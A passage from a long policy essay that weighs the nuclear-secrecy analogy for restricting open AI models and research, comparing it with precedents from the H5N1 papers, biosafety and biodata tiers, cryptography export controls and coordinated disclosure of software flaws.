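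Dario Amodei compared chips to the finished weapon. In January 2026, when the US government was moving to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, he called this "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" in Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). The comparison makes an export ban sound more urgent, but it is looser than the one with uranium because a chip does nothing until someone runs a program on it. Amodei opposes a general ban on open weights and applies the nuclear comparison to chips, whereas Hinton applies it to weights.

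Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, liken chips to fissile material and algorithmic advances (better methods for building models) to nuclear science. They examine two policies for the United States: requiring government approval before a developer trains or releases a model, and classifying sensitive research. They cite the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classification. They note that nobody has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, that only nine states have them, and that there are no widely publicised reports of a non-state group having one, but they say secrecy's part in this "may be indirect".

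Mark and Scher also acknowledge that physicists discovered the bomb's foundational science openly over several decades, and that it took infrastructure to turn that science into weapons. This weakens the argument for classifying algorithms, because if infrastructure was the bottleneck, the nuclear case supports controlling chips much more than controlling ideas.

Other proposals go further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty under which governments would ban some research on general AI methods and forbid people to fund, teach or publish it. It cites the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency that handles nuclear secrets, as a model for the office that would control the research. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the born-secret doctrine among the precedents worth studying for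 protecting algorithmic secrets.

The draft treaty would encourage research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis and climate modelling, and restrict work that makes AI more capable in general. This reverses the nuclear arrangement, in which governments left the general knowledge open and kept one application secret. Someone who says that "algorithms are the nuclear science" may therefore mean either that algorithms should stay public or that the state should restrict access to them.

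### Andreessen and Horowitz's account

Opponents of restriction also use the nuclear comparison. Marc Andreessen, a founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, used it in March 2024 to mock OpenAI's turn to closed development. According to Fortune (2024), he did not actually want the government to step in.

In July 2024, Marc Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz recorded a podcast to explain why they were endorsing Donald Trump for president. They said they had warned the Biden administration that regulating AI as a technology, rather than its uses, might mean banning kinds of mathematics. According to Fortune, Andreessen then gave what he called the White House's verbatim answer. He said officials told them that the government had classified "whole entire areas of physics in the nuclear era", that this research had vanished, and that they could do the same to any area of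 mathematics they thought was leading in a bad direction. Andreessen said he couldn't tolerate the idea that linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices on which almost all machine learning relies, might become a state secret.

This is one side's recollection, and Fortune names no official who said it. The closest thing to an official reply came from Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, who told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that his conversation with Andreessen was very different in tone. Sullivan remembered Andreessen making the fair point that a security adviser should consider the benefits of a world that runs on American AI, as well as the risks. Someone else could still have made the remark about physics. TechCrunch reports that Altman, who also attended meetings with the administration, disputed Andreessen's description. When a video of Andreessen's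 complaints resurfaced in 2026, Trump's AI adviser David Sacks replied "True", according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a partisan site. Sacks had not worked in the Biden White House.

The historical record supports only part of the alleged remark. Congress did make a broad area of applied nuclear knowledge secret by default, but the basic physics was already in print, and the secret research continued in government laboratories. Even the details of plutonium's discovery, which physicists withheld during the war, became public afterwards, according to Inference.

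### The matches side by side

| Nuclear item | AI item | Who says so | What follows | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombs on open sale | Released weights of large models | Hinton | Keep large models closed | Many large models have no dangerous capability |
| Bombs for every country | Open-weight models | Lessig | Require safeguards before release | Open models also have great benefits, as Lessig accepts |
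| Enriched uranium | Advanced chips | *Superintelligence Strategy*; Mark and Scher | Control who gets chips | People can copy a finished model without the chips that trained it |
| Bombs for North Korea | Advanced chips | Amodei | Stop sales to China | A chip does nothing without a program |
| Nuclear science | Algorithmic advances | Mark and Scher | Perhaps classify research | The science behind the bomb was mostly public |
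| Classified areas of physics | AI mathematics | Unnamed officials, according to Andreessen | Classify branches of mathematics | The basic physics stayed public, and linear algebra has uses everywhere |

None of these comparisons fits tiered openness well. Likening all large models or all advanced chips to bombs leaves little room for tiers, because nobody wants even a partly open market in bombs. Uranium grades would be a better comparison, because the rules tighten as enrichment rises.

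That comparison is awkward for supporters, though. Most of the work of enriching uranium to bomb grade is already done by the time it becomes reactor fuel, and a capable general model may need only a little more training to become dangerous. Laboratories can also measure uranium enrichment on a single scale, whereas the danger of an AI model depends on many different abilities that no instrument can measure directly.

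### Five differences, and the replies

Critics of the nuclear comparison most often object that AI has far more uses. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) points out that nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy and that the most important geopolitical use of fission is the bomb, whereas AI is useful in almost every sector. It adds that a country with more physics PhDs can also build weapons of mass destruction more easily, yet nobody regulates degrees as weapons. Anyone may study nuclear physics, but governments do restrict a small part of what physicists may publish. An American who publishes a new bomb design, for example, may be breaking the law. Tiered openness would apply a similar restriction to AI. Because AI has so many uses, mistakes about what to restrict would do more harm, and it may be impossible to separate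 the dangerous capabilities from the rest within a single model.

A deeper difference is that a model's weights can be copied freely. Klyman and Piliero observe that other countries can fairly easily notice large shipments of reactors, fuel or centrifuges. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, accepts that AI resembles nuclear technology in its possible consequences, but notes that fission requires rare materials and complex plants while released weights spread cheaply. A bomb design is also easy to copy, but it is useless without plutonium or enriched uranium, which cannot be copied. Copied weights need only enough chips to run them.

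Supporters of restriction reply that free copying is a reason to be careful before release. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. The argument for care before release is sound, but it sets a very high standard, because every developer has to comply. A government that loses one kilogram of plutonium still controls the rest, whereas once any developer publishes a dangerous model, restricting other copies achieves very little.

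Companies rather than governments are building AI. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, says in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* that it is probably the first revolutionary technology since the railroad to come almost exclusively from the private sector. The government paid for nuclear and space technology, even where companies did the work. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable machine-learning models built by companies in 2023 and two built by governments.

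Private ownership does not prevent regulation. American companies have owned reactors under licence since the 1950s, and the born-secret rule applies to private citizens. The more serious problem is that AI regulators would begin with most of the knowledge already published and capable models on people's own computers, so they could only try to restrict what comes next. American officials, by contrast, began with nuclear secrecy and then relaxed it.

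Another difference is that governments have no agreed list of dangerous AI capabilities. Several of the works that Hatz reviews contrast the disagreement about AI's risks with the unified reaction to Hiroshima, and Klyman and Piliero note that AI had not yet caused mass deaths when they wrote in 2024. The contrast is real but easy to exaggerate. Even with agreement that the bomb was terrible, American officials argued for decades about where civil enrichment ended and weapons secrets began. The draft treaty on superintelligence deals with the lack of a list by creating an office to sort research into controlled and prohibited kinds, but the office would still need some way of knowing which research is dangerous.

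Finally, unlike a bomb, AI is a tool. AI Frontiers describes it as "not a weapon at all". But nuclear inspectors also spend much of their time on things that aren't weapons, such as centrifuges and reactor fuel. The difference matters more for how much useful work a restriction would prevent. A bomb design has almost no civil use, while a model that can break into computer systems can also help their owners find weaknesses before attackers do.

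Klyman and Piliero conclude that governments should mainly regulate behaviour rather than possession. In 2015, for example, Presidents Obama and Xi pledged not to steal intellectual property through cyber operations, although neither could stop the other from acquiring the means. The Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union limited how close their forces could operate, but not what forces they could have. Such rules suit states because states can identify one another and retaliate. They do little to stop an anonymous attacker with a downloaded model. Klyman and Piliero would partly address this by holding countries responsible for their companies, as the Outer Space Treaty does.

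### The case against a non-proliferation system for AI

AI Frontiers also argues more specifically against copying the treaties, inspections and export rules that limit who can get the bomb. It describes this system as an export cartel, in which the countries that control nuclear materials supply them for energy and deny them to states that want weapons. A cartel works only if its members control something that nobody can get elsewhere. Uranium enrichment and plutonium production come close enough to meeting that condition, but the article argues that nothing in AI does.

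Chips are the best candidate for restriction. Nvidia dominates the design of advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of them, using machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML. But smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of Nvidia's best chips to China despite tight controls. Chinese firms may in time learn to make their own, and expertise in making slightly less advanced chips is already spreading. Better algorithms also let developers do more with the chips they have. The controls encourage all this, because a country that can't buy a product has a stronger reason to invest in a substitute.

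On this view, export controls can only buy time. Buchanan, who helped introduce the American chip controls, doesn't really disagree. He thinks the policy was right and wishes it had been more aggressive, but says that "if we don't use that time, we get zero points".

The article then considers open models that are slightly behind the best closed ones. If these are good enough for most businesses, most military tasks and most criminals, few people need the restricted chips or the leading models, and regulators no longer have a small group of companies to control. This part of the argument is stronger now that open models such as Kimi K3 are only months behind.

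The last argument is that AI's strategic value grows gradually as the technology improves, as it did with engines and aircraft carriers. Even an old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, so what matters is whether a state has one at all. AI Frontiers concedes that superintelligence might be an exception if it gave its creator a lasting lead, but calls the idea ambiguous and unproven.

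The strongest objection to tiered openness is that restricting a dangerous capability helps only until an open model acquires the same capability. Supporters of restrictions therefore have to show that a delay of months is worthwhile. It may be, if defenders can use that time to fix software or prepare for an attack.

The argument from gradual value weakens the comparison less. Uranium enrichment is also continuous, yet the IAEA draws a line at 20%. A particular harm can have a threshold even if general usefulness has none, because at some point a model's help becomes enough for a novice to do what he couldn't do before. The article also treats the danger that AI will help unskilled people make weapons of mass destruction as possibly hypothetical. The developers' 2025 tests of this were inconclusive.

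As an alternative, AI Frontiers recommends standards and existing bodies such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the International Civil Aviation Organization. The FDA keeps a new drug off the market until its maker has shown it is safe and effective, and Mark and Scher cite the agency as a model for approving AI systems before release. Someone can therefore reject the nuclear comparison and still want the government to decide which models developers may publish.

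The disagreement is also partly about where to start. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, as it was with nuclear weapons. A domestic system of tiers would avoid some of the cartel's problems but would not stop foreign developers from publishing weights.

### What scholars take from the nuclear case

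Most of these arguments assume that the comparison is useful only to the extent that the two technologies are alike. Hatz replies, based on a review of the academic and policy literature, that researchers mostly use the comparison in ways that don't require close similarity.

Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for works in English, then checked the reference lists of those works for more. A work qualified if it was mainly about the risks or governance of AI, engaged properly with a nuclear case or theory, and made recommendations. The 43 that qualified fall into four problem areas.

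Works in the first area study the early years of nuclear technology, and several consider secrecy. Katja Grace found that Szilard's efforts had limited or ambiguous success. Toby Ord concluded from Soviet spying that the key ideas would leak even from an AI project as secure as Los Alamos. Zaidi and Dafoe argued that secrecy can damage an organisation's deliberations and the trust that cooperation requires.

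The second area is international security. One proposal adapts nuclear deterrence to AI, so that a state trying to dominate others with superintelligence would have to expect attacks on its AI infrastructure. Another, "Chips for Peace", borrows from Atoms for Peace. Under this proposal, member countries would regulate their own advanced AI, share the benefits widely, and together withhold essential inputs from non-members.

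The third area is international institutions and treaties. Many works discuss an IAEA for AI, and most of those stress that software is hard to monitor. Some authors prefer to track chips but acknowledge limits to this approach, since chips are not radioactive and are harder to detect than uranium. The fourth area is domestic safety, where researchers borrow from the regulation of nuclear power stations. One recommendation is to require developers to show in advance that certain risks are below a set level.

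The four areas do not include what researchers may publish, so the literature offers less direct support for tiered openness than one might expect from its size. The work on secrecy comes closest, and most of its lessons are discouraging.

Hatz identifies learning from failure as one use of the comparison. The Baruch Plan, an American proposal to the United Nations in 1946, would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it, and one researcher thinks this was because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. Even if chips have little in common with uranium, that is a helpful warning for anyone drafting an AI treaty.

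The selection rules probably make the comparison look somewhat more useful than it is, because they left out works that discuss the analogy without examining a nuclear case closely. Some of the researchers add that there was only one nuclear age, so they can't check their conclusions against another. Conditions for copying nuclear secrecy directly look worse in AI than they were in physics. One laboratory's refusal was enough to defeat Szilard's plan in 1939, and AI has many more laboratories that could refuse.

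## Other precedents: pathogen research, cryptography and software flaws

Biologists, cryptographers and software engineers have also tried to restrict a dangerous part of an open science, and people in AI policy cite all three as models. None of these fields depends on anything as hard to obtain as plutonium, so their experience gives a better idea of what restrictions on knowledge can achieve by themselves.

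### The bird-flu papers

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, separately altered H5N1 bird flu until it could pass through the air between ferrets. Researchers often use ferrets to study how flu spreads among people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. When the teams sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*, US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of experts, whether the journals should publish them. Epstein (2025) notes in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the board had no legal power over publication.

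In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the findings but leave out details that could help someone misuse them. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) reports that the journals and researchers agreed, but *Science* did so on the condition that the government provide a written plan for giving the missing details to responsible scientists who asked for them. Thirty-nine flu researchers also agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, and the pause ended up lasting about a year.

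In March 2012 the board considered revised versions of the papers and reversed itself. Its report, *Findings and Recommendations* (NSABB, 2012), records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper and a vote of 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. The majority concluded that the mutations did not seem to make a virus both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They also thought that health officials could watch for the mutations in wild viruses, and that withholding the papers might damage international cooperation. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's data could enable misuse in the near term, and doubted that anyone tracking flu could use it soon. In *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* (2012), Collins accepted the majority's advice.

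Ken Berns, a board member, told Holtcamp more bluntly that "they found out they couldn't make redaction work". No good international channel existed for sending the details to people who needed them, and no agency was willing to run one. US export controls made the problem worse. According to *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits*, an article about a later dispute over horsepox, these controls cover research information that stays unpublished. Americans would have needed a licence even to discuss the withheld details with foreign health officials.

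Fouchier also needed an export licence for the paper from his own government. Dutch officials required one because they saw no other instrument available, according to a presentation published by UNODA (2021), the UN's disarmament office. He applied under protest and received the licence in April 2012. Had he published without it, he might have faced up to six years in prison, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). His employer challenged the requirement and lost in 2013. An appeal court annulled that ruling in 2015 because Fouchier already had his licence, so the case never settled whether a government may require a licence to publish science.

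The episode suggests that a system for vetted access, which limits access to people whose identity and purpose have been checked, has to exist before the dangerous result does. AI developers are better placed to set one up than the board was, because the host of a closed model already controls who uses it.

*Restricted Science* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye, 2014) argues that the board was worrying about the wrong thing, because a published method rarely lets a stranger repeat such work. The work depends on the same kind of tacit knowledge that slowed bomb-makers. In one example, two scientists transplanted bacterial genomes side by side with the same materials, and the specialist got 2,000 successful colonies while her colleague got 20. The board never interviewed the people who had done the laboratory work on H5N1, so it couldn't judge how hard the work would be to repeat. The need for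 tacit knowledge hardly protects AI models, which are finished products like computer viruses. A model might even lower this barrier in biology, if it could help a novice with the steps that papers leave out.

### Tiers for laboratories and experiments

Biologists have a much older system of tiers for their laboratories. Four biosafety levels set the precautions for handling an organism, from ordinary good practice at level 1 to the strictest containment at level 4. Under the current rules of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, a laboratory must immediately report a clear exposure at level 2, and even a possible one at levels 3 and 4 (NIH, 2026). A draft replacement would extend the rules from genetic engineering to all biohazards, according to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026).

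These levels restrict how people handle a germ, but not what they publish about it. They work because a laboratory can keep a germ in one place. A developer can do the same with a closed model, but not with an open-weight one.

The US government has separate rules on which experiments it will pay for. Epstein traces them from 2012, when officials began scrutinizing projects more closely if they used any of 15 listed pathogens and toxins and might produce any of seven effects, such as making the agent spread more easily. In 2014, after government laboratories had mishandled anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox, the White House paused funding for some experiments on flu and coronaviruses. Epstein considers a 2013 rule the most important. It allowed officials to fund research to create an enhanced flu virus only if the virus could also arise naturally, because otherwise the research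 might create the danger it was supposed to prepare for.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research", which makes a biological agent more harmful in certain ways. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, the order came one day before a 2024 policy was due to take effect and gave officials 120 days to revise or replace that policy. The resulting *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* did not come out until 20 July 2026, more than a year after the order.

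The new policy drops the list of pathogens and applies a two-part test to research on any biological agent. An experiment counts as dangerous if it aims at, achieves or substantially risks one of seven outcomes and "could result in significant negative societal consequences". The seven outcomes closely resemble the old policy's seven effects. Federal agencies cannot fund dangerous experiments. If an experiment only has the potential to meet the test, an independent body must first confirm that it does not. Institutions that break the rules can lose their grants immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years.

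The wording leaves a lot to judgement. Even some scientists who want tighter rules fear that it will confuse researchers about what the government will support, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). The American Society for Microbiology said the broad categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. AI regulators would face the same choice between a clear list of what is forbidden, which goes out of date, and a general description of danger, which stays current but leaves people unsure what is allowed.

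The policy also has two gaps that matter for AI. Its ban covers only federally funded research, and it says that stopping the rest would take new legislation. It also permits purely computational work, including software that designs new biological agents, unless a listed foreign country or institution is involved. Companies that make DNA to order are a natural checkpoint, because a computer design is harmless until someone builds it. But NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees* explains that the government's screening rules for such orders also bind only federally funded science. Funding conditions strongly influence university biologists, but they would have little influence over AI companies that raise their own money.

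In biology, the share of research that would need restricting seems to be small, which is encouraging for supporters of tiers. Holtcamp cites a review of 3,444 progress summaries sent to NIH, in which a first screening flagged 2.9% as possibly dual-use. Another review flagged 1.6% of 734 projects as more worrying but, after a closer look, found none whose results someone could readily use to harm the public. However, a biologist can put one project in a restricted tier without restricting the others, whereas a general AI model combines thousands of subjects in a single file.

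### Grading biological data

A newer proposal would restrict the biological data used to train AI models. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sorts this data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), named after the biosafety levels used for laboratories.

| Level | Data | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Almost all biological data | Anyone |
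| BDL-1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants or fungi | Users whose activity the provider logs |
| BDL-2 | Data on how viruses that could cause animal pandemics jump between species or survive outside a host | Users with a confirmed identity |
| BDL-3 | Data on what makes human viruses spread, cause severe disease or evade immunity | Users with approval for a particular purpose |
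| BDL-4 | Data on variants that do these things better than natural strains | Users who pass screening in advance |

At the top two levels, scientists would send their programs to a secure computing facility and take away only results that its staff had checked. Scientists could not export the weights of a model trained on the most hazardous data. An independent board would write the rules, which would also cover privately funded scientists. Researchers could appeal against the board's decisions.

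Bloomfield and colleagues would apply these controls only to new data, and argue that they could make open models safer to release. An open-weight model trained without hazardous data is less worrying if the people who download it can't get that data either. Useful experimental data is also expensive to produce and requires expertise, so it is the closest thing this field has to a scarce ingredient. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed controls on a narrow band of biological data. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes similar tiers for the tools themselves.

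The scheme assumes that a model needs closely related data to gain an ability. Some early experiments support this, since models trained without virus data did worse at virus tasks. But Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models predict how well a virus will thrive from genetic sequences alone. If models can learn enough from such common data, the levels would need revision.

*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a generally admiring blog post, points out that the scheme might have restricted much of the early research on the new coronavirus, including studies of how mutations affected its ability to enter cells. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. This largely answers the objection, although officials would first have to recognise the outbreak, and scientists most need to share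 data in the early weeks.

### Cryptography

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two people to communicate secretly without first agreeing on a secret key. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, had faced little competition from universities until then. According to Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets*, the NSA accepted that the two had used no classified material, but still regarded their technique as classified.

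In July 1977 J. A. Meyer sent a hostile letter to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which had published Hellman's work and was about to hold a symposium featuring more of it. Meyer, who turned out to work for the NSA, warned that such publications could break the laws on exporting arms. The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) recounts that the symposium went ahead, with professors presenting some of their students' papers so that their universities would defend them in any court case. The government took no action. Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, the NSA's director, denied that the agency had tried to suppress academic work, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had written on his own initiative.

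Inman did, however, seek a law modelled on the Atomic Energy Act that would have applied something like the born-secret rule to cryptography. An internal NSA history described the bill as "dead on arrival", according to a reader's comment on Schneier's *The NSA's Efforts to Ban Cryptographic Research in the 1970s* (2014). Congress also saw the parallel with nuclear secrecy. The House Committee on Government Operations (1980) discussed secret patents, public cryptography and nuclear Restricted Data in a single report.

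The NSA had no law to rely on, so it used persuasion and money. Landau reports in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency* that the agency asked for and received an agreement to review articles on cryptography before publication, and that it sought to fund mathematical research that the National Science Foundation would otherwise have funded. The review was voluntary, so it could slow only authors who agreed to cooperate. Landau thought that mathematicians were losing a freedom that physicists had lost at Los Alamos and biologists had lost in 1976, when NIH began regulating genetic engineering.

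Export controls had more force. The government classed encryption as a munition, and its rules covered technical information as well as products. According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), officials even applied them to scientific meetings inside the United States, because foreigners might attend. American companies had to sell weaker encryption abroad than at home.

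The controls weakened in the 1990s as the internet spread. Online shops and banks needed strong encryption, and the programmer Phil Zimmermann had put a free encryption program, PGP, on the internet. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise called the Clipper chip, which would encrypt calls strongly but let police with a court order decrypt them. Companies, scientists and civil liberties groups objected, and the government abandoned it. In 1996 a court ruled that encryption code is protected speech, in a case brought by Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student. By 2000 the government had lifted most restrictions on exporting retail and open-source encryption.

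Cryptography is the most discouraging of the three precedents for anyone who wants to restrict AI research or weights. Like a model's weights, it is information that anyone can copy. US export controls probably delayed the spread of strong encryption, but they most burdened companies that obeyed the law, and foreign competitors could sell encryption that American companies weren't allowed to export.

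But encryption is mainly a means of protection. Its spread hurt the NSA by making spying harder, but nobody can kill thousands of people with a cipher. Inman later thought he should have worried less. *An Early History of the Crypto Wars* (Sean, 2015) reports him saying that he would have taken an interest in how quickly the academics could make their systems available. The history is therefore good evidence that restrictions on information are hard to maintain, but it does little to show that lifting them is always safe.

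### Software flaws

Under a custom called coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a software flaw first tells whoever can repair it, then waits a fixed time before publishing the details. The wait allows time for a repair before criminals can use the published details. The prospect of publication gives the software's makers more reason to repair the flaw quickly, before a criminal finds it independently.

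*Thoughts on open source AI*, an online essay, gives the example of SHA-1, a widely used formula that produced a short fingerprint of a file, used to detect changes to the file. Google found a way to defeat SHA-1 and published proof that the attack worked, without enough detail for others to reproduce it immediately. It gave people 90 days to stop using SHA-1 before releasing the method.

The essay proposes treating an open-weight model like a newly found software flaw. Before release, evaluators would fine-tune the model and combine it with other tools, as its users could, to look for serious new harms it would make possible. They would then disclose their findings, and the developer would work with others to protect society against those harms. If the model could write convincing fraudulent e-mails, for instance, someone would first have to distribute a free tool that detects them. The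 developer could release the weights once the defences were ready, or immediately if evaluators found no serious new harms, but would never release a model that enabled an attack with no possible defence.

Unlike ordinary coordinated disclosure, this plan has no deadline. A developer might wait ten years for a defence, and the people who ought to build it would have little reason to hurry. The essay suggests fining companies that delay. Its author had a deeper worry that a few evaluators might miss harms that millions of users would find, and endorsed the plan only about halfway. One reader replied that nobody could rule out every new harm and that small developers couldn't afford to try, so the plan would effectively ban open models for all but the richest companies.

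The plan also relies on open models staying well behind closed ones, so that defenders can use the better models first. The essay's scenario has a gap of two years, but in August 2026 Scott Alexander estimated about six months. Six months may still be enough to fix software, since 90 days was enough for SHA-1, although many owners are slow to install fixes. It is far too short for defences against a new disease, which could require new vaccines, better monitoring and changes to buildings.

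According to the essay, biologists discourage open discussion of possible attacks, partly because society can't fix its weaknesses to disease as easily as a company can fix a program. When Kevin Esvelt thought of using gene editing to spread a trait through a wild population, he told nobody, not even his adviser, until he was sure the idea would help defence more than attack.

### How the three compare with the nuclear case

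| Field | Scarce physical ingredient | How long secrecy can last | Does disclosure help defenders? | Does the field police itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Plutonium or enriched uranium | Perhaps a few years against a capable state | Very little | Briefly, in 1940 |
| Pathogen research | Partly: samples, made-to-order DNA and laboratory skill | Uncertain | Yes, but often slowly | Partly |
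| Cryptography | None | Not long, once universities took up the subject | Yes, greatly | Very little, through voluntary review |
| Software flaws | None | Until someone else finds the flaw | Yes, once a repair is possible | Yes, by custom |

Restrictions have lasted longest where there is something physical to guard. A government trying to control the weights of a trained model is in roughly the position the NSA was in when it tried to control cryptography in the 1990s. Controlling training is closer to the nuclear case, because training needs a great many chips.

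Secrecy also fails when other people can make the same discovery. Diffie and Hellman worked out public-key cryptography without any leak of the earlier secret work, and two laboratories made H5N1 spread through the air between ferrets at about the same time. Open-weight developers are only months behind the leading AI companies, so a secret about how to build a capable model probably won't last much longer than that.

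Whether defenders benefit from disclosure depends on the capability, so a single rule for all dangerous AI would be a mistake. Coordinated disclosure is a sensible guide for releasing a model that finds software flaws, provided the software's owners get the model first. A model that helps design pathogens is closer to the H5N1 papers. Defenders gain something from its release, but they may need years to act on it, and attackers could use the model in the meantime.

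Self-policing has worked best when participants gave up little. A person who reports a software flaw still gets the credit after 90 days, and the physicists' committee of 1940 similarly protected its authors' credit. Biologists have had less success. Holtcamp cites a survey in which only 7.7% of the 155 journals that responded had a written policy on dual-use papers. In 2005 a leading journal published a study of how terrorists might poison the milk supply, although the government had asked it not to. AI developers have stronger reasons to defect than any of these people, because if a company holds back an open model for six months, a competitor may release a better one.

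## Whether AI research itself should, or lawfully could, be restricted

Tiered openness leaves AI research public and restricts only the most dangerous models. Some proposals, such as the draft treaty on superintelligence, would restrict research too, because published methods make dangerous models cheaper for everyone to build. People disagree about whether that would be wise, and American law would make it very difficult. But companies are free to keep their own research secret, and many now do.

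### How much research is still public

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described most leading AI developers as highly but not completely open. Researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences, sometimes with the code. The companies had selfish reasons for this. Talented researchers want to build a reputation, so they prefer employers who let them publish. A company can also profit from giving an idea away if that makes something else it sells more valuable. But a company that publishes a discovery loses the chance to be the only one using it.

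As the commercial stakes rose, some of the leading companies became more secretive. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, training data and training methods, citing competition as well as safety. None of the 68 models that RedMonk graded met the G7's standard for open-source AI. "Open research" in 2026 therefore describes only part of the field, mainly work from universities and developers of open-weight models, plus whatever the closed companies choose to release.

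Companies decide what to keep secret based on its commercial value rather than its danger. A company has a strong reason to hide a cheaper way of training models, but much less reason to hide a way to get past a rival's safeguards.

Commercial secrecy may not stop spies either. Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs* argues that new algorithms will soon matter more than a computing cluster 10 or 100 times larger, but that a spy could pick them up at "any SF party" or by looking through office windows. If that is even half true, commercial secrecy works badly, because it keeps research from honest outsiders but not from foreign intelligence services.

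### The case for publishing

Publishing AI research lets outsiders check it, which Bostrom suggests may help safety more than performance. Developers who overestimate their system's capability will soon find out, because capability is fairly easy to test, but they get less feedback on safety and so have more need of independent critics there. Outsiders may also put more of their effort into safety, since they have less to gain from selling the product. Bostrom accepts that an unusually careful group might be worse off, because opening its work would bring in people who care less about safety.

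Openness also makes it harder for one company to monopolise the benefits of AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, who considers the near-term dangers of proprietary systems "considerably higher than any imagined catastrophe" from the misuse of open ones. It also quotes a complaint that some large companies favour government licences because they would rather not compete with open source. Both remarks are about models, but secret research would protect large companies in the same way, since newcomers rely on published methods. The complaint may well be fair, but a company that lobbies out of self-interest can still be right about the danger.

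A third argument is that secrecy achieves very little because important ideas leak anyway. The philosopher Toby Ord (2022) studied the making of the atomic bomb for lessons about new technologies. He estimates that even if an AI group were as secure as Los Alamos, its key ideas would reach rivals roughly two months to two years after each breakthrough. In July 1941, for example, a secret British report concluded that a bomb was practical. Moscow had a summary by September, about the same time as the American scientists Britain was trying to persuade. Ord expects secrets to be even harder to keep in peacetime or in a commercial company. He acknowledges that only the Soviet Union spied so successfully, perhaps because so many educated Westerners sympathised with communism, but he guesses that spying will continue to work well.

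Secrecy can also reveal information. In 1940 Soviet physicists inferred that the United States was working on a bomb because the names of prominent American scientists had disappeared from the journals. The first printing of the Smyth Report included a sentence about reactor poisoning, a problem the government had meant to keep secret. Officials removed the sentence from the second printing, but Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and learned from the deletion that the problem was important.

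One of the most important secrets, in Ord's view, was that a bomb was feasible. Governments were reluctant to spend heavily on something that might never work, and the Soviet Union expanded its programme as soon as the bombing of Hiroshima showed that it could. An AI company can't keep this kind of secret for long if it wants customers, because once it sells a model with a new ability, every rival knows that the ability is achievable and worth paying for.

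Ord's estimate is a weaker argument for publishing than it first appears. The leaks he describes went to the intelligence service of a great power, whereas publication gives the same idea to everyone, including groups that could never have placed a spy at Los Alamos. A delay of two months to two years is also useful if defenders have something to do with the time. Ord concludes that developers should work on safety alongside capability, because a developer that leaves safety until the end will probably have lost its lead by then. He doesn't conclude that they should publish everything.

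His history also notes that in 1940, while Fermi was withholding his measurement of carbon, Soviet physicists published a correct account of graphite as a moderator in the *Physical Review*. The countries that would have benefited seem not to have noticed. Publication doesn't guarantee that an enemy will read a paper or understand its importance, although papers were easier to overlook before computers could search the literature.

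### When publication helps attackers more

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) give the most careful treatment of the opposing case in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. They ask whether publishing a piece of research would increase or reduce the deliberate harm people do with it. The answer depends on what attackers could do with and without the paper, and on whether defenders could use it to build a protection that people would adopt.

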